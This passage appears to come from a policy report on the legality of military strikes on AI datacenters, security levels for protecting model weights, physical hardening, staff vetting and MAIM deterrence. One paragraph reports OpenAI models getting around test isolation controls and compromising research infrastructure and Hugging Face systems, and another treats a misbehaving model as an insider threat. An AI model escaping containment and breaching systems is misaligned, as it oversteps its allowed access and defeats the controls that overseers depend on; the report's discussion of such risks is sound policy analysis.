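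Even when a datacenter is a military objective, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no numerical threshold for "excessive". The attacker must also take all feasible precautions, which include verifying the target and choosing weapons, timing and targets that put fewer civilians at risk.

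### Which civilian harm counts

The law has no separate category for objects that serve both civilians and armed forces, which are often called "dual-use". Under the majority view, military use of any part of a building makes the whole building a military objective. The Just Security primer supports a minority view, in which the rest of the building stays civilian if the attacker can identify the military part and hit only that part. An attacker must assess each building on a campus separately, just as it may not destroy a whole fuel depot merely because some of its tanks hold military fuel.

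When a datacenter has both military and civilian parts, the United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts in judging whether an attack is proportionate, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, does count it.

| Expected harm | American and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian technicians or neighbours killed or injured | Counts | Counts |
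| Damage to civilian buildings nearby | Counts | Counts |
| Damage to civilian customers' servers in the same building | Does not count | Counts |
| Patients who die because a hospital loses its systems | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| Mere inconvenience, such as being unable to order food | Does not count | Does not count |

Most of the harm in the Gulf in March, when banks and payment services failed, fell somewhere between inconvenience and death. Klonowska and Schmitt describe it as unsettled whether a loss of service counts as civilian harm if it causes no death, injury or physical damage. They would count Dubai residents' trouble with their bank accounts only if it led to something like severe hunger. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) takes a broader approach, in which an attacker must assess all reasonably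 foreseeable harm to people who rely on the datacenter for essential services. UNIDIR reports that states also disagree about whether data is an "object", so the permanent loss of a family's records may not count as civilian harm.

The harm from striking a datacenter is hard to foresee because an attacker rarely knows who its customers are. When a datacenter in Strasbourg burned down by accident in 2021, more than 3.6 million web pages went offline. Anyone could have predicted widespread disruption, but not which clinics or water companies would lose their systems. However, the duty to take precautions includes making a reasonable effort to find out who the customers are.

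The toxic smoke from a datacenter's burning batteries, plastics and diesel is a more direct danger. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a British charity that studies war and the environment, cites a conservative count of 27 attacks by 17 October 2026. It warns that many datacenters stand in populated areas and that little is known about the pollution such attacks cause. Foreseeable illness among neighbours counts in the proportionality assessment. The protocol's separate ban on severe environmental damage has a much higher threshold, which one fire would be very unlikely to reach.

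### The American "war-sustaining" view

The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* counts objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability" as military objectives. The usual example is oil that a country exports to pay for its war. Most states and the ICRC reject this reading because almost any business in a country at war could be said to sustain the war.

Casey Biggerstaff, who also teaches law at West Point, partly defends the American position in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026). He writes that the United States looks for a traceable link between an object and military operations, rather than treating everything that earns money as a target. That link is easier to show when a state depends heavily on one source of revenue. Ukraine's security service says oil supplies around 90%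 of Russia's defence budget.

No AI company comes close to that. A cloud provider's taxes go into a general budget, so even on the American view its revenue would be a weak reason to bomb it. A stronger argument would be that its computers help design or build weapons. If China adopted the American view, the United States would have more to lose, since it has far more AI infrastructure.

### A shared cloud site, a training campus and an office

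Suppose one building runs a bank's payments and the software that a military command uses to choose targets. The military use makes the building a military objective if disabling it would hinder the command. The harder questions are whether the harm to the bank's customers would be excessive and whether the attacker had a less harmful option. If a cyber operation could cut off the command without stopping the bank's payments, then in the ICRC's view the attacker would have to choose it where feasible. Attacking the command's headquarters might also achieve the same result with less harm to civilians.

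Klonowska and Schmitt write that the object itself must serve the military, so a contract between a cloud company and a military does not make all of the company's buildings targets. Alcala and Nasu accept a contract as evidence of intended military use, but only if it covers the equipment in question. Iran could not learn from Amazon's share of the Pentagon's main cloud contract what ran in a particular building in Dubai.

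A training campus with no military customer is probably not a lawful target under the mainstream view. It has no military use, and the Just Security primer requires reliable evidence that the enemy will use an object militarily, not just that it could. Alcala and Nasu, however, think computers with exceptional processing power could be lawful targets before any military use, because a military might use them for battlefield simulations. Their test would still require a definite advantage, which is hard to show if the campus is months from producing a model that forces might never adopt.

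Past training doesn't make a datacenter a lawful target. Amazon's Indiana campus was used to build Claude, which helped American forces choose targets in Iran, but the legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos told The Intercept (2026) that the campus's legal status depends on how it is being used when it is attacked. If engineers were adapting a military version of the model there at the time, that could make it a target. This distinction could be hard to maintain, since the Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI and SpaceXAI, and one campus might train both their commercial and their military versions.

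Commercial datacenters could also become lawful targets if the military's own datacenters are destroyed. Biggerstaff cites US Navy guidance that a civilian airport's runways may qualify as a military objective once the military's own runways are unusable, because the military would be expected to move there. The same reasoning could apply to commercial datacenters that are ready to take over military work, and the argument is stronger the more the state has prepared them to do so.

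The case for targeting a company office is the weakest of the three. Iran listed the offices of several American technology companies as targets, but a company is not an object, and its size or military contracts do not make every building it owns a military objective. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* makes this point about 21 Ukrainian strikes on a Russian online retailer. An office might qualify if engineers there run a military's targeting software during a war, but an advertising sales office would not. Offices also hold many people and little equipment that laptops couldn't replace, so an attack would tend to kill many civilians for a small military advantage.

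The datacenter's employees are civilians, who lose protection only while they directly participate in hostilities. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ICRC's test requires an act that is likely to cause military harm or hurt protected people, has a direct causal link to that harm, and is designed to help one side against the other. Hickey and colleagues warn that an enemy might apply this test to engineers who refine a model for identifying targets. The causal link seems too weak if the engineers only improve a general tool, but stronger if they adjust the software during a particular operation.

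### What an attacker has to know

An attacker must establish that a datacenter is a military objective before attacking it. Under the prevailing view, which the Pentagon's manual shares, the attacker must treat the datacenter as civilian if doubt remains. Iran said the purpose of the March attack was to identify what the datacenters did for enemy forces, which it was required to establish beforehand.

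Cloud computing makes it difficult to verify whether a datacenter is a military objective. Providers keep their customers' work secret and move it between buildings as demand changes. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even the providers may not know which services a datacenter supports. Google executives reportedly worried that they couldn't tell how the Israeli military was using their cloud.

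Suppose a planner knows that the enemy's targeting software runs in one of ten similar buildings but can't tell which. Striking all ten would be unlawful, because the attacker must assess each building separately and each has only a 10% chance of being a military objective. This is true even though striking all ten might make military sense, since it would stop the software and destroy the spare capacity.

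Secrecy strengthens a datacenter's legal protection, but it also makes violations harder to prove. An owner who wants to show that a bombed building was civilian may have to reveal who its customers were. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026), a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, rejects both ignoring military use wherever civilians share the building and treating any building with some military use as simply military.

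### Opinions on the strikes of 2026

Most of the lawyers who have commented doubt that Iran's March strikes on Amazon were lawful. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) calls them likely war crimes because there was no sign that the datacenters served military AI. Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026) reports that Vincent Boulanin, an expert on military AI, thought the site was very likely purely civilian. SMEX, a digital rights group, takes the general position that datacenters should not be lawful targets.

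Klonowska and Schmitt think the public evidence on the Gulf datacenters is too thin for a definitive verdict. They consider American military use of the sites unlikely, since Pentagon rules normally require contractors to keep its data in the United States or on American bases. But they think any reliance on the sites for operations in the region would have made them military objectives. Kalpouzos considers datacenters that support the Pentagon's main cloud contract lawful targets. The clearest cases would be the cloud regions that Microsoft and Amazon reserve for the Pentagon, but Iran is not known to have hit one. Iran's best argument therefore depends on a military use that nobody has shown.

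Moffet and Travers also examined American and Israeli attacks on at least two datacenters in Tehran, which they date to 5 March. They had too little information to reach a conclusion but thought the attacks risked being indiscriminate. The later missile strike on Bank Sepah's datacenter is a difficult case because the bank pays soldiers, which is closer to sustaining a war than to fighting it. The strike would therefore be easier to defend under the American view than under the majority one.

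Russia's claim that the Be-Mobile datacenter in Kyiv handled battlefield intelligence is unproven, but if true, it would make the datacenter a military objective. Ukraine said it struck Yandex in retaliation, which is a weaker legal justification because Additional Protocol I, which binds both countries, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would need to show that each Yandex datacenter supported Russian forces, a claim Zelensky had made about the retailer's warehouses that July.

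Retaliation doesn't justify Iran's July attack on Amazon in Bahrain. Under customary law, a state may take reprisals only against the state that broke the law, and only after a warning and under other strict conditions, according to the Just Security primer. Bahrain had not bombed the Iranian nuclear site. Iran also claimed that Amazon served American military intelligence. That claim was legally relevant, but it required evidence that this particular building was serving that purpose in July, after customers had been moving out for months.

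### American and Chinese positions

The Pentagon's manual, which gives the clearest American position, accepts the two-part test and the presumption of civilian status, treats a partly military building as a military objective, and adds the war-sustaining view. It also disputes that customary law bans reprisals against civilian objects. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth criticised "stupid rules of engagement", which Moffet and Travers read as a sign that protection for datacenters would weaken. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders and can be stricter than the law, so relaxing them does not change what the law forbids.

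China is bound by Article 52(2) as a party to the protocol. In 2024 it launched a global initiative to strengthen compliance with humanitarian law, together with Brazil, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan, South Africa and the ICRC. In December 2026 the initiative's 133 member states adopted a declaration promising better protection of civilians and human control over military AI, according to Xinhua's *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026). These commitments are too general to settle when a shared cloud site becomes a lawful target.

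The initiative has also been drafting guidance on digital technology in war, due by the end of 2026. In *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, an account of the talks, ICRC legal adviser Zhou (2026) stresses that not every military use turns civilian infrastructure into a military objective. Zhou wants states to clarify in peacetime which uses do.

### Separating or marking civilian computing

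The law already requires states to take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians from attacks. Moffet and Travers conclude that states must physically separate military from civilian datacenters, as they must keep munitions factories out of residential areas. The ICRC asks for separation where feasible. UNIDIR considers it an open question whether the duty requires separation.

Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that a military could avoid datacenters that serve civilians, keep its most sensitive data in separate datacenters, or at least stay out of those that hold health or banking data. South Korea runs its own defence datacenter, and when North Korea attacked it, civilian services were unaffected. Israel argues that commercial clouds give it computing power that its own datacenters can't match. Hickey and colleagues add that many technology companies can't yet separate military from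 civilian work, and suggest labelling military workloads as a partial substitute.

Separating military from civilian computing protects civilians but can leave the military more exposed. A purely military datacenter is lawful to attack and easier to identify, and an attacker has far less civilian harm to weigh. It may also have fewer places to move its work. In the earlier example of a cloud region that processes a command's intelligence, if separation removed the spare capacity, the loss in a 30-day war would rise from 40% to 60%. A state could avoid this by building several military datacenters, but that would cost much more than renting space in commercial ones.

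Marking protected sites would be cheaper but cover less. The ICRC is developing a "digital emblem", a secure electronic marker that would identify the servers of hospitals and some humanitarian organisations during a cyber operation, much as a red cross identifies an ambulance. A prototype deployment was announced in July 2026. The emblem isn't designed for banks or cloud companies, and it would not prevent a missile strike on a building that houses both hospital and military servers.

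Hickey and colleagues also advise companies to publicise which of their facilities are civilian and what harm an attack would cause, since an attacker would then have to take that into account. But if a company did this for nine of its ten datacenters, an attacker could infer that the tenth probably served the military.

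## What protection AI companies and states would need

The law treats most commercial datacenters as civilian, but that did not prevent the strikes of 2026. Defending frontier AI infrastructure requires locks, guards, spare parts, intelligence agencies and air defences, and no single organisation controls all of them.

| Threat | AI company | Cloud provider | Utility | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
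| Criminal hackers | Secures its software and accounts | Secures its servers and networks | Secures its control systems | Investigates and prosecutes |
| State hackers seeking model weights | Makes theft slower and costlier | Makes theft slower and costlier | No role | Shares intelligence, threatens a response |
| Disloyal staff | Vets and monitors employees | Vets and monitors employees | Vets and monitors employees | Checks records that companies can't see |
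| Tampered or withheld parts | Asks chipmakers for security features | Tests parts, keeps spares, uses several suppliers | Keeps spare transformers | Warns about suppliers, builds reserves, negotiates |
| Power failure | Moves work to other sites | Runs generators and batteries | Restores the grid | Gives repairs priority |
| Drones | Moves work to other sites | Adds barriers and limits fires | Protects substations | Shoots drones down or licenses others to |
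| Cruise and ballistic missiles | Moves work to other sites | Spreads capacity over many sites | No role | Provides missile defence and deterrence |

No company can supply missile defence or deter a government. Companies also have too little reason to pay for some of the protection they could supply, because other people would bear part of the harm from a stolen model or a lost military cloud region. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

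### Security levels for weights and networks

Most of the debate about protecting model weights uses a scale RAND proposed in 2024. Each security level (SL) is defined by the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic hackers | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
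| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, the researchers identified 38 kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. A thief needs only one of them to work. The SL scale measures protection against theft, so a datacenter could meet SL5 and still burn down after a drone strike.

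RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five similar security levels for the techniques and know-how behind a model. This knowledge is harder to protect than weights, because a rival might learn a technique from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI labs, published a first draft of rules for the top security level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would require a lab to disconnect its most sensitive network from all outside networks. The lab could train models and use them internally on this network but could not serve the public from it, so SL5 mainly suits unreleased models.

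Inside that network, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each within a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there, and researchers could not write and run code interactively. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop a thief from sending out the weights even if every other defence failed. The rooms would follow American construction rules for rooms where intelligence secrets are handled, with no windows where possible, shielding against radio emissions, and guards who can respond to an alarm within five to fifteen minutes.

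These rules could make training less efficient. Suppose two sites jointly train a model with two terabytes of weights, exchanging an update of that size once a day. Each site would send out 730 terabytes a year, while RAND's suggested cap of 5% of the weights per year would allow 0.1 terabytes. Compression could shrink the updates, but probably not by a factor of 7,300. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying encrypted drives between sites each day, but they call the idea speculative and accept that training across distant sites may prove infeasible under their rules. Companies that already link campuses in several states would have to stop doing so for their most sensitive models or find another method.

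The draft also depends on chips that nobody sells yet. Thiergart and colleagues want an AI chip whose memory can't be read even by the server it sits in. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, that protection depends on the server's main processor, and commercial security designs generally don't protect against attackers with physical access to the hardware. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so labs have to request them well in advance.

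Thiergart and colleagues therefore start with the measures that take longest. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. They think SL5 matters most for a lab close to fully automating AI research, and OpenAI expects such automation by 2028, so their target may be too late. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank behind the group, current best practice falls short of SL5, and on the default path automated research will probably arrive before SL5 does. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has published a proposal for a national sprint to SL5, written by some of the researchers who devised the scale.

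Government standards are at an earlier stage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most widely used security standards with the needs of training clusters and concludes that none were designed for such clusters. For example, existing standards do not cover checkpoints well. These are saved copies of an unfinished model that let its owner resume training after a failure, but a thief who copies one has the model as it stood when it was saved.

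According to the same analysis, ordinary monitoring tools may be unable to keep up with the traffic inside a training cluster, and owners will hesitate to stop a run to investigate because idle chips are expensive. Amazon's Indiana campus cost $39.3 billion. If that cost is spread evenly over five years, each idle day wastes about $21.5 million. This estimate is somewhat too high, since buildings last longer than chips, but it shows why a security team might struggle to get permission to shut everything down on a suspicion.

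In July 2026, speakers at a workshop held by the US standards agency, NIST, presented the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). The same month, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) set out NIST's own draft advice, which was open for comment until 25 September. The advice is voluntary and covers only computing, storage and access to them. NIST has left buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to a parallel project.

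### The field's priorities

Gekker and colleagues' July 2026 agenda is the broadest attempt to rank what needs doing. More than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society contributed. Fourteen scored the options at a workshop, and seven others judged how hard each would be to carry out.

The experts rated a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI as the most important measure, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. The measures they rated most cost-effective were much more modest: a public library of security tools, specifications for testing defences with simulated attacks, and plans for responding to incidents. Only information sharing and a risk framework for AI agents ranked in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. Many of the measures rated most important were also among the most expensive and complex.

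The ranking deserves some caution. A different group of fourteen people might have produced a different order, and deterrence is listed first in the agenda's summary but tenth in the heading of its own section. Three of the contributors work for Irregular, which sells the kind of testing that ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the work with the conflict in mind. None of the priorities deals directly with defending buildings or power supplies, because the agenda is mainly about cybersecurity.

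### What the labs say they protect against

The labs' published security goals have mostly not included defending against the most capable states. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers. It described more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on data leaving the secure environment. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically. Anthropic argued that its model would add little to what those states could already do, but this argument gets weaker as models improve.

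Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL3 for a model that greatly accelerates AI research and SL4 for one that could fully automate it, while Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 at that point. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, though its acknowledgements state that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

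Security incidents are the best public evidence of how well the labs' defences work. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) reports that the security start-up Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026, reached the company's internal code and submitted a harmless change as proof. Harjas concludes that a state could easily steal the labs' secrets, and that American labs should not push ahead until they can stop such theft.

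The break-in supports the first half of that claim better than the second. Hacktron did not take any weights, which a lab should guard more closely than employee accounts. But internal code contains many of the techniques that RAND wants to protect, and a start-up has far fewer people and far less money than the attacker in the SL5 definition. The speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said some labs still kept weights on researchers' own machines as well as in datacenters.

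The controls that isolate AI models during testing are another weakness. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models got around these controls in internal cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, so a released model would not normally behave this way, but the controls were supposed to work in those conditions. OpenAI now asks governments to require AI developers, and the companies that run or use their models, to secure the systems they control.

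Thiergart and colleagues treat a misbehaving model as a kind of insider. They expect defences against foreign states to work against such a model too, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

### Buildings, power and spare parts

Dispersal is the most useful physical protection because it works against every kind of attack. In the earlier example, losing a campus that carried 30% of the inference load left a 10% gap because the other sites could absorb only 20%. If the owner splits that campus into three sites with 10% each, losing one leaves no gap, and an attacker would have to destroy all three to cause the original 10% gap. The owner pays for extra land, grid connections and guards, and loses some training efficiency if one job has to run across several sites.

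*Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025) also calls for backup across several clouds and for automatic switching between commercial and government computers. Yandex had to improvise a backup with its competitors in October 2026. Such arrangements work only if the other computers have spare capacity, since they would have their own users.

Hardening limits the damage from a hit. Fire, smoke and water caused much of the damage in 2026, so fire walls and separate ventilation for each hall may help more than a thicker roof. Ukraine has surrounded power transformers with gabions (wire cages filled with stone) and concrete shelters. These stop fragments and many drones, but a direct hit from a large missile can still destroy the transformer inside.

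Burying a datacenter protects its servers much better than building it above ground. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, has a datacenter in tunnels under a hill in Guizhou, and the UAE was considering underground sites after the Iranian strikes. But a campus that uses a gigawatt of electricity has to release about a gigawatt of heat, so much of the cooling equipment stays above ground, along with the power lines. Tunnelling would probably also take longer than the roughly two years companies now take to build a campus, and few AI companies would accept the delay.

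Defenders need a cheaper way to shoot down drones than Patriot missiles, which cost about $4 million each, while an Iranian Shahed costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000. The San Francisco start-up Impact Drones plans to offer autonomous interceptor drones to datacenters, airports and grid operators, according to ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026). The company announced the project in August, so there is no record of how well it works.

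Legal limits and a lack of trained staff also make it harder for datacenter owners to defend against drones. Alexei Lukatsky, a consultant at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, told the Russian state news site Vesti in October 2026 that datacenters need protection from drones as much as oil refineries do. He said that Russia had only recently begun to let private companies buy such defences, and that the companies had no specialists who could operate them. American law has generally allowed only government agencies to shoot down or jam drones.

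Missile defence is the state's responsibility. A Patriot battery with its missiles costs around $1 billion, about 2.5% of what the Indiana campus cost, so money alone would not rule it out, but batteries and interceptors are scarce. The US Army has about fifteen Patriot battalions for the whole world, and in a Pacific war its commanders would want them at airfields and ports. President Trump's planned national missile shield, Golden Dome, would cover datacenters along with the rest of the country. He put its cost at $175 billion in May 2025, and independent estimates were much higher.

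On-site power keeps a campus running when the grid fails, and Rough recommends microgrids, local networks that can operate on their own. Diesel is a poor choice for long outages at full power, because a campus drawing 1,000 MW would burn roughly six million litres a day, or about 200 tanker loads. Gas turbines don't need tanker deliveries, but they depend on a pipeline, and buyers of large turbines already wait several years. Powering only a small part of the campus would be cheaper. Five percent of the full load would take about ten tanker loads of diesel a day and could run around 35,000 H100s, which is plenty for military and emergency users.

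Spare transformers give the most protection for the money. A large transformer costs several million dollars. Even at $10 million, a spare would add about 0.03% to the cost of the Indiana campus, and it could shorten an outage from two years to weeks. American utilities already share spare transformers through industry programmes, which datacenter owners could join or copy. Stockpiling chips makes less sense because they lose value while they sit in a warehouse, so owners do better to install them at another site and use them.

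### Staff

Thiergart and colleagues divide a lab's staff into five tiers by how much damage each person could do. Everyone would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and applicants for the two highest tiers and their referees would also be interviewed. The lab would repeat the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. Some staff would have to report foreign contacts or travel, and the highest tier would accept restrictions after leaving the company.

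Only people in the highest tier could enter the most secure rooms unescorted, and two people would always have to be present. Keeping two people at one post around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or about ten employees once holidays and illness are included. Three or four such posts would take all of the few dozen people that some of RAND's experts would allow near the weights.

Escorts would also slow repairs. A technician from a chip or cooling company would need a top-tier employee alongside at all times, and after an attack dozens of technicians might be waiting. The owner could reduce the delay by clearing a repair crew in advance.

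A company vetting its own staff can call referees and search court records, but it can't consult intelligence files on foreign agents. Thiergart and colleagues therefore expect that labs may need government help, through classified contracts, information sharing or new laws. Gekker and colleagues rank government-supported background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness. Requiring full security clearances would be much more disruptive, because they normally require American citizenship and many of the leading researchers at American labs are foreigners. Some would leave, possibly for a rival, taking with them some of the knowledge the clearances were meant to protect.

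### Suppliers

Under the SL5 draft, labs would test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to check that the security features work and that the chips reject unauthorised software. Sampling is good at catching a fault that affects every chip but much worse at catching a few chips that someone altered in transit. If 100 of the 110,000 processors in a cluster were compromised, testing 1,000 at random would find at least one about 60% of the time, assuming the test always detects a compromised chip.

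Some parts are easy to buy from a second supplier. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different companies on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. They ask for a diversity of AI chip suppliers only "where feasible". An owner could buy from Google or Amazon as well as Nvidia, but TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, so buying from all three would not protect the owner against the loss of Taiwan's factories. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that buyers have little power to demand better security when there are so few vendors.

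Rough proposes requiring domestic sources for essential components. Since the United States imports most of its large transformers, a strict rule would delay construction for years. Stockpiling spares protects operating sites much sooner. Chinese-made parts such as circuit boards and optical links are small enough to store cheaply.

### What governments required and offered by late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest requirement. It obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, with enforcement from August 2026. California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish how they protect unreleased model weights. Neither law requires companies to prepare for missile attacks. Britain classed datacenters as critical national infrastructure in 2024, which makes it easier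 for the government to help in an emergency.

Section 1513 of the annual US defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a framework of physical and cyber security standards for the AI it buys, to protect against insiders, poisoned data and tampering, according to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025). AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the Pentagon must weigh the requirements against their cost. The framework would not affect a lab with no Pentagon contract.

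President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 was broader in scope but is voluntary. It created a framework for frontier models (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Testing what a model can do reveals little about how well the company guards it.

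Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Two bills would address parts of this problem. A House bill would have Congress's auditors examine how companies protect model weights and would set up centres for testing AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A Senate bill would define the theft of weights as a "covered incident" for companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon (U.S. Congress).

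Governments have done least to protect datacenter buildings. One offer is land on military bases, which have fences and armed guards. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* reports that the act requires the Pentagon to consider energy needs when it puts datacenters on bases. Moving a commercial datacenter to a base would protect it from intruders but might expose it to missiles, because it would be beside lawful military targets.

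### Concentration, secrecy and location

One large campus is cheaper to guard than ten small ones, but it is also a better target. The SL5 rules favour concentration by keeping each weight enclave in one building. South Korea's defence datacenter brought more than a thousand military computer systems together, which made them easier to manage, but the North Korean hackers who broke into it in 2016 took about 235 gigabytes of classified files, according to Rough. Unreleased weights belong in two or three heavily guarded places, because theft is the main danger. Inference for military users is better spread across many sites, since the main danger there is an outage and the public can usually already use the same models.

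A company that publishes details of its defences helps attackers, but if it publishes nothing, outsiders have to take its security on trust. The government has also disclosed little. In August many details of the White House's process with AI companies were still confidential (Tucker, 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*). By mid-October the administration had still not released its framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Auditors with security clearances could inspect a lab in private and publish only whether it met a named security level. This would need agreed tests for each level. Gekker and colleagues list such tests among their priorities, but the SL5 draft does not yet include them.

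Sites abroad, such as the Stargate campus in the UAE, offer quick access to power, land and money but are closer to likely wars. Mehdi Paryavi, a UN adviser who founded the International Data Center Authority, thinks modern warfare calls for a complete overhaul of how Europe builds AI infrastructure (Kitson, 2026, *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets*). In *Data centres are the new front line* (Euronews, 2026), he urges Europe to slow down its "AI factories", the computing centres that the EU is helping to fund. The case for slowing down is stronger in Poland or Finland than in Portugal. Slowing down everywhere would leave Europe more dependent on datacenters in other countries, whose safety it can't control.

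Rough favors keeping critical government work on American soil. This makes sense for work that American forces can't do without, but forces abroad would then depend on long cables. A company could instead keep its newest weights at home and run older models abroad, where theft or destruction would harm it less.

### Insurers and the case for waiting

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so owners need separate cover, which became more expensive after the strikes on the Gulf. Insurers can influence design by charging less for sites with fire walls or spare parts. They can also influence it as datacenter customers. According to the Russian technology site CNews, the Russian insurer VSK now wants the datacenters that hold its own data to resist drone attacks. It decided in July 2026, before Ukraine struck Yandex, that a Tier III rating was no longer enough. Tier III means that staff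 can maintain the equipment without shutting the site down.

Many owners outside war zones could reasonably decide that spending on hardening is premature. Suppose hardening adds 5% to the cost of a $39.3 billion campus, or about $2 billion, and halves the damage from an attack. It pays for itself only if the chance of a devastating attack during the campus's life is at least 10%, or about 2% a year over five years. Few people would put the risk that high for Indiana, and those who did would probably be expecting a war between great powers. The same spending looks easier to justify in Bahrain, where missiles and drones hit Amazon's site in the first year of the war.

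The argument for public money is that the calculation leaves out harm to everyone except the owner. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share the cost of security that companies can't justify commercially, but they also warn that naming AI assets as strategic could reveal their value to an enemy. A fair objection to SL5 for released models is that open-weight models are only about three months behind the best public ones, so a lab might spend heavily and slow its own research to protect a short lead. The objection is weak for an unreleased system that can automate AI research.

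Waiting is riskier for measures that take years. Nobody can add security features to a chip after the factory has made it, or replace a large transformer within a month. Barriers against drones take months at most, so a datacenter owner in Ohio can wait to build them until the danger looks closer.

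## Threatening a rival's AI projects as deterrence

Some people want frontier AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that great powers can deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any such attempt. This form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), works only if rivals can still reach each other's datacenters.

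### Peacetime sabotage and wartime paralysis

MAIM and system destruction warfare both involve disabling AI infrastructure, but for different reasons. In system destruction warfare, a commander tries to paralyse the enemy by attacking whatever its forces are using now, and needs it disabled only until the battle or the war is decided. Under MAIM, a government that fears a rival's future AI attacks the computers producing it, probably before any war, and needs to delay the project by months or years.

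The main target for preventive sabotage is a training campus, even though its loss matters little in a short war. A cloud region that runs a headquarters' software is a better target in wartime but the wrong one for prevention, and hitting it could convince the rival that a war had begun.

The PLA's textbooks show that it plans to cut an enemy's flow of information in a campaign, but they are little evidence that China would interfere with an American training run in peacetime. Efforts to stop nuclear programmes are better precedents for attacks on a rival's AI projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the cyberattacks on Iran, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's.

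### What MAIM claims

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that the only state to have it could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. The state might also lose control of it, which would endanger its allies too. They think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs a better one. Rivals would try to stop this before it finished.

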